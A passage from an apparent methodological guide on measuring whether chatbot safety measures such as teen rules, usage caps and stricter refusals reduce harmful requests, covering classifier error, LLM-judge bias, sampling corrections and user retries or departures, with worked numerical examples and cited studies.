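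The account holder gets about a week's notice of the switch. Someone with a forbidden question may wait for it, which lowers requests before the birthday and raises them after it. If users put off 0.02 requests each, the gap between requests before and after the birthday widens by 0.04, even if the rules prevent none. Leaving out the weeks around the birthday reduces this error. OpenAI is also introducing the automatic switch gradually, so the analyst needs the date on which each account left the teen version.

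As with a classifier threshold that moves, data from before a rule can show how much of the jump has other causes. If harmful requests already jumped by 0.02 at age 18 before the invented service had any teen rules, and jump by 0.06 afterwards, the rules account for 0.04. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) derives the bias that arises when continuity fails and uses other periods to remove it, with the effect of fiscal laws on the debt of Italian municipalities as its example. The basic method assumes that treatment in one period does not affect outcomes in the next. The paper also extends it to effects that carry over and to running variables that change with time, and an analysis of age needs both extensions.

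ChatGPT users who said they were under 18 already had extra safeguards before age prediction arrived in January 2026. The earlier jump therefore would not show what happens without teen rules, and the comparison would measure only the effect of later changes.

### How a cap lowers the count

A usage cap can reduce harmful requests just by reducing requests of every kind. The hypothetical service has a million conversations a month when it introduces a two-hour daily limit, which reduces that number by a fifth.

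| | Conversations | Harmful requests | Flag rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 1,000,000 | 400 | 40 |
| After, if it cuts all use equally | 800,000 | 320 | 40 |
| After, if it cuts mostly ordinary use | 800,000 | 360 | 45 |
| After, if it cuts mostly harmful use | 800,000 | 240 | 30 |

The developer should report both the count and the rate. In the second row, reporting only that harmful requests fell by 80 would leave out the loss of about 200,000 conversations, nearly all of them harmless. In the third row, a reader who saw only the flag rate might think the cap had backfired, although there were 40 fewer harmful requests.

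The flag rate can also fall without any change in how users behave before they reach the cap. Before the cap, the 800,000 conversations within people's first two hours of the day might have had a rate of 30, and the 200,000 later ones a rate of 80, for a total of 240 + 160 = 400 harmful requests. Cutting off the later conversations produces the last row of the table, even if every user behaves as before for two hours and then stops. An analyst can check for this by comparing the first two hours of use before and after the cap. If the rate in those hours was 30 in both periods, the cap worked only by ending long sessions, which may be all the developer wanted.

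### Usage under the cap

A two-hour cap applies to every user, including those who stop at 1 hour 55 minutes. Using minutes of use as the running variable, and comparing users who stopped just short of two hours with users who reached the limit, therefore does not compare uncapped users with capped ones. The cap also limits the running variable itself. The log records two hours both for users who wanted another five minutes and for users who would have stayed until midnight.

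Economists call the pile-up at the limit bunching, and it shows how often the cap binds. Suppose that before the cap, the invented service saw 300 cases a month in which a user's total for the day fell in the last ten minutes before two hours, and 2,000 in which it went over. If 1,700 daily totals a month fall in those ten minutes once the cap is in force, the excess is 1,400. In the other 600 of the 2,000 cases, users may have stopped earlier, stayed away or continued on a second account. A rise in new accounts at the same time would point to evasion. The analyst still has to find out how many harmful requests the lost hours would have contained.

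A reminder can produce bunching without forcing anyone to stop. ChatGPT for Teens suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). If 5% of the teenagers still chatting would normally stop in any five minutes, and 12% stop in the five minutes after the reminder, the reminder probably persuaded about 7% to stop. They may come back an hour later, so the analyst should also add up the whole day's use.

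Comparing teenagers' use before and after August would not measure the effect of introducing break reminders, because ChatGPT had begun suggesting breaks a year earlier, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) reported. OpenAI's announcement of the teen version describes the reminders but gives no figures for their effect on use or harmful requests.

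### Exposure to a cap

A cap that applies to everyone still affects some people more than others. Somebody who used the service for 20 minutes a day loses nothing, while somebody who used it for five hours loses three. An exposure design measures how much the cap would have taken from each user, based on their use before the developer announced it, and checks whether harmful requests fell more among those with more to lose:

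Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β(Eᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ.

Yᵢₜ is the number of harmful requests user i makes in month t. Eᵢ measures exposure as the share of user i's usage time before the announcement that exceeded the daily limit. The other terms are as in the earlier regressions. Use after the announcement can't measure exposure, because people may already be cutting back or using the system more before the limit takes effect.

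The simplest version compares two groups. Here the heavy users spent 40% of their time beyond the limit, and the light users never reached it.

| Harmful requests per user per month | Before the cap | After the cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Light users | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.38 |

With these figures, β is −0.38/0.4 = −0.95, or about 0.1 fewer harmful requests for each tenth of a user's time that the cap removes.

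Much of this drop may be mean reversion. If the analyst picked out heavy users by last month's use, the group includes people who were off work or briefly obsessed with the chatbot, and their use would have fallen without the cap. To measure that fall, the analyst can select heavy users the same way from a month half a year earlier, when there was no cap, and follow them into the next month. If their requests fell from 1.00 to 0.80 while light users stayed at 0.20, the method gives −0.20 with no cap in place. That leaves −0.18 as the cap's effect, less than half of the first estimate.

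Separating the months that define exposure from the baseline month also helps. For a cap announced in May, the analyst could classify users by their average usage from November to January and use April as the baseline. By then most temporarily heavy users will have returned to their normal usage. The design still assumes that heavy and light users would have had parallel trends without the cap, and it misses any effect the cap has on both groups equally.

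### China's limits on gaming time

The closest thing to using usage logs to test a time cap comes from video games. From 1 November 2019, China required game companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to shut them out between 10 pm and 8 am. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed seven billion hours of play in China from the 11 weeks before that date and the 11 weeks after. The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games.

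Their main outcome was heavy play, meaning at least four hours a day on at least six days in a week. They report that the average weekly share of player profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, which multiplies the odds by 1.14. Before seeing the data, they decided to treat only a doubling or halving of the odds as meaningful. Several other countries, including Poland and Russia, had larger increases over the same weeks, and a comparison with neighbouring parts of East Asia showed no significant effect. Zendle and colleagues conclude that the policy was most probably ineffective.

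The data contain no ages, so they cannot support that conclusion for the minors whom the rule covered. The games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors accounted for the same share of heavy play in the Unity data, ending all their heavy play would have lowered the overall figure from 0.77% to 0.72%. That drop would have looked like a small fluctuation, far short of the halving that the study required. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule, so the share may have been higher before, but minors would have had to account for about half of all heavy play to produce a halving.

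Even the direction of the change is unclear. The paper also includes a table of the odds of heavy play in each week after the rule relative to each week before it. If the table is read as its caption explains, heavy play was lower after the rule in 87 of the 121 pairs of weeks, and about 11% lower on average. This is almost exactly the reverse of the headline result, so either the table or the overall figure must be inverted. The caption's reading puts peaks in late August, around the October holiday and in January, which fits the calendar. But average playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week, which fits the headline result. The change is small in either case.

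Each Unity profile also follows one player in one game. A child who spent an hour on each of three games would break the limit but appear as three light players. Zendle and colleagues tried to account for changes in who was playing by following 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks. After allowing for a gradual decline, they found that the odds of heavy play were 25% higher under the rule. But this sample leaves out anyone who gave up a game because of the rule.

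Most Unity games come from small companies, which may have enforced the rule less strictly than the large ones. If some minors moved to these games when the large companies shut them out, heavy play could rise in this data while falling in the country as a whole. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility but warn against reading much into such a small increase.

China tightened the limit in September 2021 to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In the Unity data, the share of profiles with heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%. By contrast, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, reported less gaming under the 2021 rule among adolescents in general, not only among heavy players. Both findings could be right, because the Unity data cover players of all ages. A chat service that records age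 and links each person's sessions could compare minors with adults directly, which the Unity data did not allow.

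## Errors in detecting harmful requests

Most of the worked examples so far have treated the flag rate as an exact count of harmful requests. In practice a classifier does the counting, and it misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless conversations. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If each conversation contains at most one harmful request, then

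observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose 40 of every 100,000 conversations contain a harmful request, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It catches 32 of the 40 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 99,960, so the log shows about 82 flags. About 60% of these are false, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99.95% of harmless conversations. OpenAI says in a footnote to its October 2025 figures that detecting a useful share of rare unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives.

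### Errors that stay the same

If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both regions and both months, the log understates the policy's effect.

| Per 100,000 conversations | True rate | Logged rate | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated region, before | 40 | 82.0 | 42.0 |
| Treated region, after | 30 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| Comparison region, before | 25 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Comparison region, after | 22 | 67.6 | 45.6 |
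| Difference-in-differences | −7 | −5.6 | +1.4 |

Each logged rate includes about 50 false flags, which cancel in the subtraction, but missed requests shrink the estimate. The estimate equals the true effect multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, or −7 × 0.7995 ≈ −5.6.

On the proportional scale, the error comes from false flags. The logged rates give (74.0/82.0)/(67.6/70.0) = 0.93, a reduction of about 7%, when the true reduction is 15%. If the classifier missed some harmful requests but never flagged harmless ones, the ratio would be correct, because the same sensitivity would multiply all four rates and cancel out.

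False flags also add noise. With a million conversations per region per month, the standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.4, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −16.2 to 5.0. The developer would probably conclude that the policy had no detectable effect.

### Errors that change with the policy

A change in the classifier's error rates can make the safety change appear to have an effect when it has none. If sensitivity in the treated region falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while the true rate stays at 40, the classifier catches 28 harmful requests instead of 32, and the measured rate falls by 4. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) uses the term "treatment-conditional" for error rates that depend on the treatment.

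Small changes in the false positive rate matter even more, because that rate applies to nearly every conversation. A rise from 0.05% to 0.06% in the treated region would add about 10 flags per 100,000 conversations, more than enough to hide a true effect of −7. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses to estimate how often people see forbidden content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues tune the system's labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, for the same reason.

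A safety change can alter detection in several ways, most simply when the developer releases a new classifier along with the policy. *RealGuard* (2026) reports tests in which one safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, caught 63% of harmful requests and another, Roblox Guard, caught 84%. Switching from the first to the second in both regions at once would still leave some bias in the estimate. If nothing else changed, flagged requests per 100,000 would rise by 8 in the treated region but by only 5 in the comparison region, which has fewer harmful requests, so the policy would appear to have added 3 harmful requests per 100,000.

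Detection can also change if the classifier reads the model's reply as well as the request. Many developers now give a language model the written policy and ask it to judge whether a conversation breaks it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 such judges which of two replies was safer, when the only difference was that one began with an apology. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R leaned towards the other. These are old models, but if a new policy makes the chatbot apologise more, a judge with a similar bias towards apologies may stop counting some requests as harmful, even though users are asking for the same things.

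A judge can also mark safe replies as unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked a judge's labels on 500 replies and found 43 that it had wrongly marked unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. Training a model to explain its refusals could therefore raise the number of replies marked unsafe.

Counts of harmful completions have a similar weakness. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people found a substantive answer in 136 of 500 replies that a judge had labelled as refusals. That study tested cultural knowledge, not harmful requests, but the same mistake in a safety log would make a refusal policy appear to have prevented harmful completions that still occurred.

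Users may reword refused requests in ways that the classifier also misses. This would lower the classifier's sensitivity only where the policy applies. Testing on ordinary data gives little protection against this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that score well on such data can become unreliable on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

Human review can change the count too. Staff often watch a new policy closely and may clear false flags only in the treated region. If they removed half of the 50 false flags there, there would be 25 fewer flags even if users' requests stayed the same. If they instead searched treated accounts for harmful requests the classifier had missed, the policy would look worse than it was.

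#### When one score both filters and measures

Another problem arises when the intervention and the measurement use the same score. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, report a Pinterest experiment that removed items scoring above a cutoff for one of two content categories. Estimates based on those scores showed the categories' share of views falling by 27% and 36%, while labels from a language model showed falls of 19% and 23.5%.

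Xu and colleagues treat the two methods as agreeing, and chance could explain the gaps. But both gaps are in the direction we would expect if the filter removes what the score detects and leaves what the score misses. A chat service that uses the same classifier to block and count harmful requests could overstate its success in the same way, so it should count them with a different classifier.

### How far language models agree with people

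Recent studies give mixed evidence on whether a language model can replace human reviewers. Like *SARSteer*, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) and *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared language-model judges with people on whether replies were unsafe. *MHSafeEval* (2026) made the same comparison for counselling dialogues. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

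| Study | Items that people checked | Kappa, judge against people |
|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 replies | 0.86 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 replies | 0.81 |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 examples, final replies | 0.74 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 counselling dialogues | 0.33 to 0.39 |

In the counselling study, the judge and the experts agreed 78% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was low. Most of the dialogues were probably harmful, in which case two raters would often agree by chance.

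These studies judge replies, so they provide little evidence of how well a model recognises harmful requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) did test requests, but it compared judges only with one another, not with people. On requests about violence, crime and similar topics, none of the six judges rated more than about 7% as safe. On requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for help with automated decisions, the share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81%, depending on the judge. The choice of judge is therefore likely to affect a count of requests for improper financial advice more than a count of requests for bomb instructions.

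High agreement in a test is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate in real traffic, because the tests contain far more harmful material. In *SARSteer*, the judge wrongly flagged 43 (14%) of the 314 replies that people considered safe. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 14,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations. The rate would be much lower for ordinary chats about recipes or homework, but the developer has to measure it on those chats. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.05%, the developer would need to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags.

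Human raters also disagree, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Pinterest compares its judge with the majority vote of three human reviewers. A majority vote reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but it doesn't resolve what an unclear policy means.

### Rescoring with a frozen classifier

The first remedy is to score the old and new logs from both regions with a single frozen version of a classifier. The developer should save the model and any prompt it uses. Relying on another company's model is risky because providers often update their models without notice, as Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*.

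The frozen classifier should receive only the user's text, so that the wording of a refusal can't affect the score directly. The wording can still affect what the user writes next. Scoring only the first message of each conversation avoids that problem but misses later requests, so reporting counts for both first messages and all messages makes sense. Some later messages, such as "now do the second one", are hard to interpret without the model's reply, so the classifier may have lower sensitivity than one given the whole conversation.

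Freezing the classifier prevents version updates from changing the count, and using its raw scores removes the effect of extra human review. But a frozen classifier may miss reworded requests, such as new variants of a jailbreak it used to recognise, so the developer also needs to measure the classifier's errors after the policy starts.

### Labelling samples and correcting the estimate

The next step is to draw a random sample from each region in each month and have people label it. Reviewers should see the user's text without knowing the region, the month, the classifier's score or how the model replied. Otherwise their expectations about the policy could affect the labels.

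The analyst can then correct the flag rate. One classic method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, rearranges the formula for the observed rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

With an observed rate of 82 and the correct error rates, this gives 40. If the labelled sample put the false positive rate at 0.06% instead of 0.05%, the answer would be 27. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the classifier barely distinguishes harmful from harmless text. If the classifier flags nothing, the log cannot show how many harmful requests there were. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for transaction agents, concludes that only independent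 human labels can limit the range of possible values in that case.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate but applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. The invented service would always need the correction, because 50 of its 82 flags are false.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and the false positive rate separately:

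corrected rate = flag rate in the full log − (flag rate in the labelled sample − human-labelled rate in that sample).

In the treated region before the policy, the classifier gives a rate of 82 on the full log. If the labelled sample shows that this is 42 too high, the corrected rate is 40. This method works with any classifier, though a poor one makes the result less precise, as long as the labelled sample is representative of the log.

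Each region and month needs its own correction. Mozer shows that if an analyst pools all the labels into one correction, the estimated treatment effect keeps a bias equal to the difference between the groups' average errors, however many labels there are. In the earlier example, the policy had no effect, but sensitivity fell from 0.8 to 0.7, so the count fell from 42 to 38. A pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both months, which leaves the false reduction of 4. Separate corrections give 40 in both months.

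#### Design-based supervised learning

A more flexible method lets the analyst label some conversations with a higher probability than others. It comes from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, and gives each conversation a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R/p) × (Y − g).

Here g is a model's predicted probability that the conversation is harmful, and Y is the human label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. R is 1 if a person labelled the conversation and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the analyst would choose it for labelling.

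1. Choose p for every conversation, never setting it to zero, and draw the sample for people to label.
2. Split the log into parts. For each part, train the prediction model on labelled conversations from the other parts.
3. Calculate the corrected labels.
4. Run the difference-in-differences regression on them, with standard errors that reflect how the developer assigned the policy.

Suppose a conversation has a prediction of 0.1 and a 1% chance of being labelled by a person. If nobody labels it, its corrected label is 0.1. If a person labels it harmful, the corrected label is 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 90.1, and if harmless, it is −9.9. These values make no sense for one conversation, but over many conversations they average to the true rate.

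Egami and colleagues simulated labels that were 90% accurate and found that 95% confidence intervals that ignored the errors contained the true value only 40% of the time. In their test on misinformation, a language model with 78% accuracy misjudged the share of misinformation by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with a hundred human labels reduced the bias to almost zero. Harmful requests are far rarer than the categories in their tests, so a chat log would need many more human labels.

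### The cost of labelling rare requests

A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the treated region before the policy would contain about four harmful requests and five false flags. The correction would have a standard error of about 24 per 100,000, more than three times the effect the developer wants to measure.

With so many false flags, simple prediction-powered inference is noisier than using the human labels alone. The variance of its correction is proportional to the number of conversations on which the classifier and a perfect reviewer would disagree, which is 58 per 100,000 (50 false flags and 8 missed requests). The variance of the human-labelled rate is proportional to only 40. Mozer describes a refined version that gives the classifier's flags less weight, here 32/82 = 0.39, which lowers the 58 to about 28. Even so, the developer would need more than a million labels per region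 per month to reduce the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate to 2.5 per 100,000.

Concentrating on conversations with high scores takes much less work. The table shows one way to do this for a million conversations from the treated region in the month before the policy.

| Classifier score | Conversations | Harmful requests | Conversations to label | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
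| High enough to flag | 820 | 320 | 820 | 1 |
| Just below that | 5,000 | 70 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Lower | 994,180 | 10 | 2,000 | 497 |

Labelling every flagged conversation removes all the false flags. In the middle band, reviewers would find about 14 harmful requests in the sample, representing about 70 in the whole band. Repeating this in both regions and both months takes about 15,000 labels. Leaving aside the lowest band, the standard error of the estimate is about 4.5 if the classifier misses requests in the same pattern each time. This is below the 5.4 from the uncorrected log, and the estimate is no longer biased towards zero.

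This sample measures the lowest band poorly. Reviewers would usually find nothing there, and the estimate would be about 39 per 100,000 instead of 40. But in about one sample in 50 they would find a harmful request, and its weight of 497 would raise the estimate to about 89. Finding nothing in 2,000 conversations rules out only rates above about 150 per 100,000 in that band. If users have found a wording that scores close to zero, this sample will probably miss it. The analyst has to assume that such requests changed by the same amount in both regions, or look for them in other ways, such as user reports.

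Pinterest's system samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added so that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. Its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score made confidence intervals 46% narrower. Weighting by its fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights in the estimate.

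Pinterest can afford 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area because a language model does most of the labelling, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. With that many labels, it can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in how often people see forbidden content. An AI developer could also use a language model to label conversations, but the count of harmful requests would then include the model's false positives. People would still have to check the conversations it marks as harmful and a sample of the rest.

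### Privacy and deleted logs

All these remedies need the text of old conversations, which the developer may have deleted or promised not to read. Egami and colleagues' method also assumes that the whole collection is available when labelling begins. Pinterest labels content without using the identities of the people who viewed it, restricts access to the samples and keeps them for a limited time. Private chats are harder to protect because the text can identify the writer. Removing names helps but may hide what makes a request harmful, such as a threat against a particular person.

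Deletion biases the estimate if users are more likely to delete harmful conversations than ordinary ones. Suppose that when the analyst rescores the logs, users have deleted 30% of harmful conversations and 10% of the others from the month before the policy, but none from the month after. In the treated region, a constant true rate of 40 harmful requests per 100,000 would appear to rise from 31 to 40. In the comparison region, a constant true rate of 25 would appear to rise from 19.4 to 25. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be an increase of 3.3 harmful requests per 100,000, although the policy had no effect.

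Scoring every conversation at the same age, such as 30 days, would largely prevent this error, unless the policy itself makes users delete more. Scoring conversations as they arrive is safer still. The developer can then keep the score, classifier version, region and date after the text is deleted, subject to its privacy rules. It should also draw the samples for human labelling as conversations arrive, because labellers need the text to check whether the classifier was right.

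A service may keep flagged conversations longer than the rest to investigate abuse. Reviewers could later identify the false flags, but not the harmful requests that the classifier missed. If the classifier's sensitivity fell when the policy started, reviewers could not detect the drop from the remaining records.

Some text may be off limits to human reviewers from the start, for instance because a business customer's contract forbids review. The corrected estimate then covers only the remaining users. Applying the error rates measured on those users to everyone assumes the classifier works equally well on conversations that nobody may read, which the developer cannot check from its logs.

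## What users do after a refusal, and where requests go

A refused user can stop asking, try again, leave the service or take the request elsewhere. Even a perfect classifier counts only the requests that reach the service, so users who stop asking and users who ask elsewhere can produce the same count.

Suppose the invented service has a million conversations a month, including 400 harmful requests from 200 people who each send two. A stricter refusal policy then changes the behaviour of 100 of these people, who each have 50 conversations a month.

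| What the 100 people do | Harmful requests in the log | Flag rate | People sending them | Harmful requests anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 400 | 40.0 | 200 | 400 |
| Stop asking but keep using the service | 200 | 20.0 | 100 | 200 |
| Try each request twice more | 800 | 80.0 | 200 | 800 |
| Leave the service and stop asking | 200 | 20.1 | 100 | 200 |
| Send their harmful requests to a rival | 200 | 20.0 | 100 | 400 |

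After a refusal, a user may stop making harmful requests, leave the service, or take the harmful requests to a rival, and all three look almost the same in the log. A developer can recognise users who left because their ordinary conversations disappear too. But a user who takes only harmful requests to a rival, and still uses this service for ordinary ones, looks exactly like a user who stopped making harmful requests.

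### Retries

The service refused 60% of harmful requests under the old policy and refuses 90% under the new one. Let r be the share it refuses, and q the share of refusals after which the user tries again. If users stop once they get an answer, each person who sets out to get harmful material sends an average of

1/(1 − rq)

requests, and eventually gets an answer with probability (1 − r)/(1 − rq).

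If users try again after five in six refusals, the new policy raises the average number of requests per person from two to four. Suppose that, because of the policy, 80 of the 200 people also don't ask at all. The other 120 send 480 requests, so the flag rate rises from 40 to 48, even though 40% fewer people are seeking harmful material.

Retries can also hide part of a drop in the number of people asking. When the flag rate fell from 40 to 30, the number of requests fell by 25%, from 400 to 300. At four requests each, those 300 came from 75 people, so the number of people asking fell by 63%. But if users now retry after only half of refusals, the 300 requests came from 165 people, and the number of people asking fell by 18%.

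A developer with account identifiers can count the accounts that send at least one harmful request, and can treat repeated attempts at the same thing within, say, an hour as one. It can also measure the share of people who eventually get an answer. In the example with frequent retries, that share falls from 80% to 40%, so the new policy protects less well than one would expect from its 90% refusal rate.

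### The effect of a refusal on the next message

Kireyev estimated how refusals affect whether users continue, using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations from a public demonstration site. Chatbot output is partly random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. For example, GPT-4 Turbo received exactly the same prompt in ten conversations, and it refused nine times and answered once.

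A language model classified whether the chatbot's first reply in each conversation was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev described each prompt by its moderation score and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The main method uses these to predict the probabilities of a refusal and of the user continuing, then compares refused conversations with answered ones that had similar prompts.

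The study covers 15 models in 19 model-dataset pairs, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal made the user 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of the WildChat results.

| Model | Sample | Effect, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Chosen for risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
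| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Chosen for risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | Chosen for risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | General traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | Chosen for risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Chosen for risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chosen for risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

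The two rows for GPT-4o concern the same version of the model, so the effect seems to depend on who is asking as well as on the model. For the model Koala, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for the prompt reduced the difference to 3 points. This is because people who send risky prompts tend to write fewer follow-up messages whatever the reply.

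#### What the comparison assumes

The estimates are causal only if, among conversations with similar prompts and moderation scores, refusals are unrelated to how likely the user was to continue. This assumption could fail if the model reacts to something in the wording that the embedding misses. Kireyev calculates that in six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result; the other seven are less robust to such a factor.

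The method also needs a model that refuses some prompts and answers similar ones. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, so it answered too few similar prompts for a precise estimate. A developer whose model refuses nearly everything under a new policy would have the same problem.

Another problem is that the study counts a user who abandons a refused chat and asks again in a new one as having disengaged. This could be common. In the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from the same hashed IP address. In one pair, someone sent the same prompt twice in a month, dropped the conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo refused, and continued the one in which it answered. Kireyev repeated the comparison using pairs from different addresses and found negative effects at least as large. But the refused users in those pairs may also have started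 again elsewhere, so this result does not rule out the problem.

#### Continued use is not harm

The outcome measures continued use, and the next message after a refusal may be harmless or harmful. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users retried or escalated the refused request in 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal. The share was the same across all 13 cases. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to persistent users. The estimate shrinks from +8.2 to +1.9 when the pairs come from different addresses.

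Kireyev treats a lower chance of another message mainly as bad for the company, because it loses users. For a safety team it may be partly good, since many of the missing messages would have been further harmful requests. The team could check by running the same comparison on a different outcome, such as the number of harmful requests the account sends in any conversation over the next 28 days. But like the estimate at a classifier threshold, this estimate would miss any deterrent effect on people who were never refused.

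### When users disappear from the log

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities for hate speech (the "Great Ban"). Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,540 regular members of 15 of these communities who also commented elsewhere on the site. Over the next seven months, 15.6% of them posted nothing, compared with 1.8% of a comparison group from three large communities that stayed open.

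The members who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, with average scores of 0.167 and 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for those who stayed then fell to 0.141. Comparing everyone active before the ban with everyone active after it would show a fall from 0.150 to 0.141, about a third of which came from departures.

*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier before-and-after analysis, put the fall among those who stayed at 6.6%, while the later paper reports 4.1%. The earlier paper used medians and the later one averages. The later paper's comparison group does not explain its smaller figure, because the fall from 0.147 to 0.141 among those who stayed is already 4.1% before subtracting the comparison group's change. The comparison group's average fell by only about 0.001.

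The comparison group matters much more for the amount of activity. Former members of the closed communities wrote 32% fewer comments on the rest of Reddit after the ban, but the comparison group also wrote 28% fewer, since some people who are active in one period always leave by the next. Relative to the comparison group, the ban reduced comments by about 6%.

Cima and colleagues assume that the ban did not affect the comparison group, because none of its members had posted in the closed communities. Spillover is still possible, because the two groups could still argue with each other elsewhere on Reddit.

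#### Following accounts or counting all traffic

An AI developer can choose whose requests to count. Suppose 1,000 accounts with a history of harmful requests averaged one harmful request a month before a stricter policy, and 200 of them then leave. The 200 that left had averaged 2 a month, and the other 800 had averaged 0.75.

| Harmful requests per account per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
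| Only the 800 accounts that stay | 0.75 | 0.60 | −20% |
| Accounts active in that month | 1.00 | 0.60 | −40% |
| All 1,000 accounts, with leavers counted as zero | 1.00 | 0.48 | −52% |

The last row gives the change in what these accounts send to the service. The first row describes people who stayed, and the second combines their change in behaviour with the effect of departures. If the policy works partly by banning accounts, the second and third rows will show a fall even if every banned user keeps making harmful requests elsewhere.

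Counting all traffic adds newcomers. If they send 100 harmful requests, the total falls from 1,000 to 580, or by 42%. Some newcomers may be users who left and opened new accounts, and an analysis of only the fixed set of accounts would wrongly count them as having stopped. Others may have come for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as an advertisement. Reporting both figures, and the newcomers' requests separately, lets a reader see how much the result depends on newcomers.

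#### Bounds for missing users

For harmful requests sent anywhere, the leavers' number is unknown, and zero is only the lowest possibility. If they send an average of L requests a month elsewhere, the average for the original 1,000 accounts is

0.48 + 0.2L.

If the leavers still send requests at their old rate of L = 2, the average is 0.88, a reduction of 12% instead of 52%. If nothing else changed, the policy reduced these people's harmful requests overall unless the leavers now send more than 2.6 each, 30% more than before. An analyst may be able to judge whether that is likely without knowing L.

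A different question is whether the policy changed the behaviour of people who would have stayed either way. Suppose that in a comparable region without the policy, all 1,000 accounts stay and average 0.88 requests in the later month. Comparing this with 0.60 gives an effect of −0.28. But the 1,000 include about 200 people whom the policy would have driven away, and nobody knows which ones.

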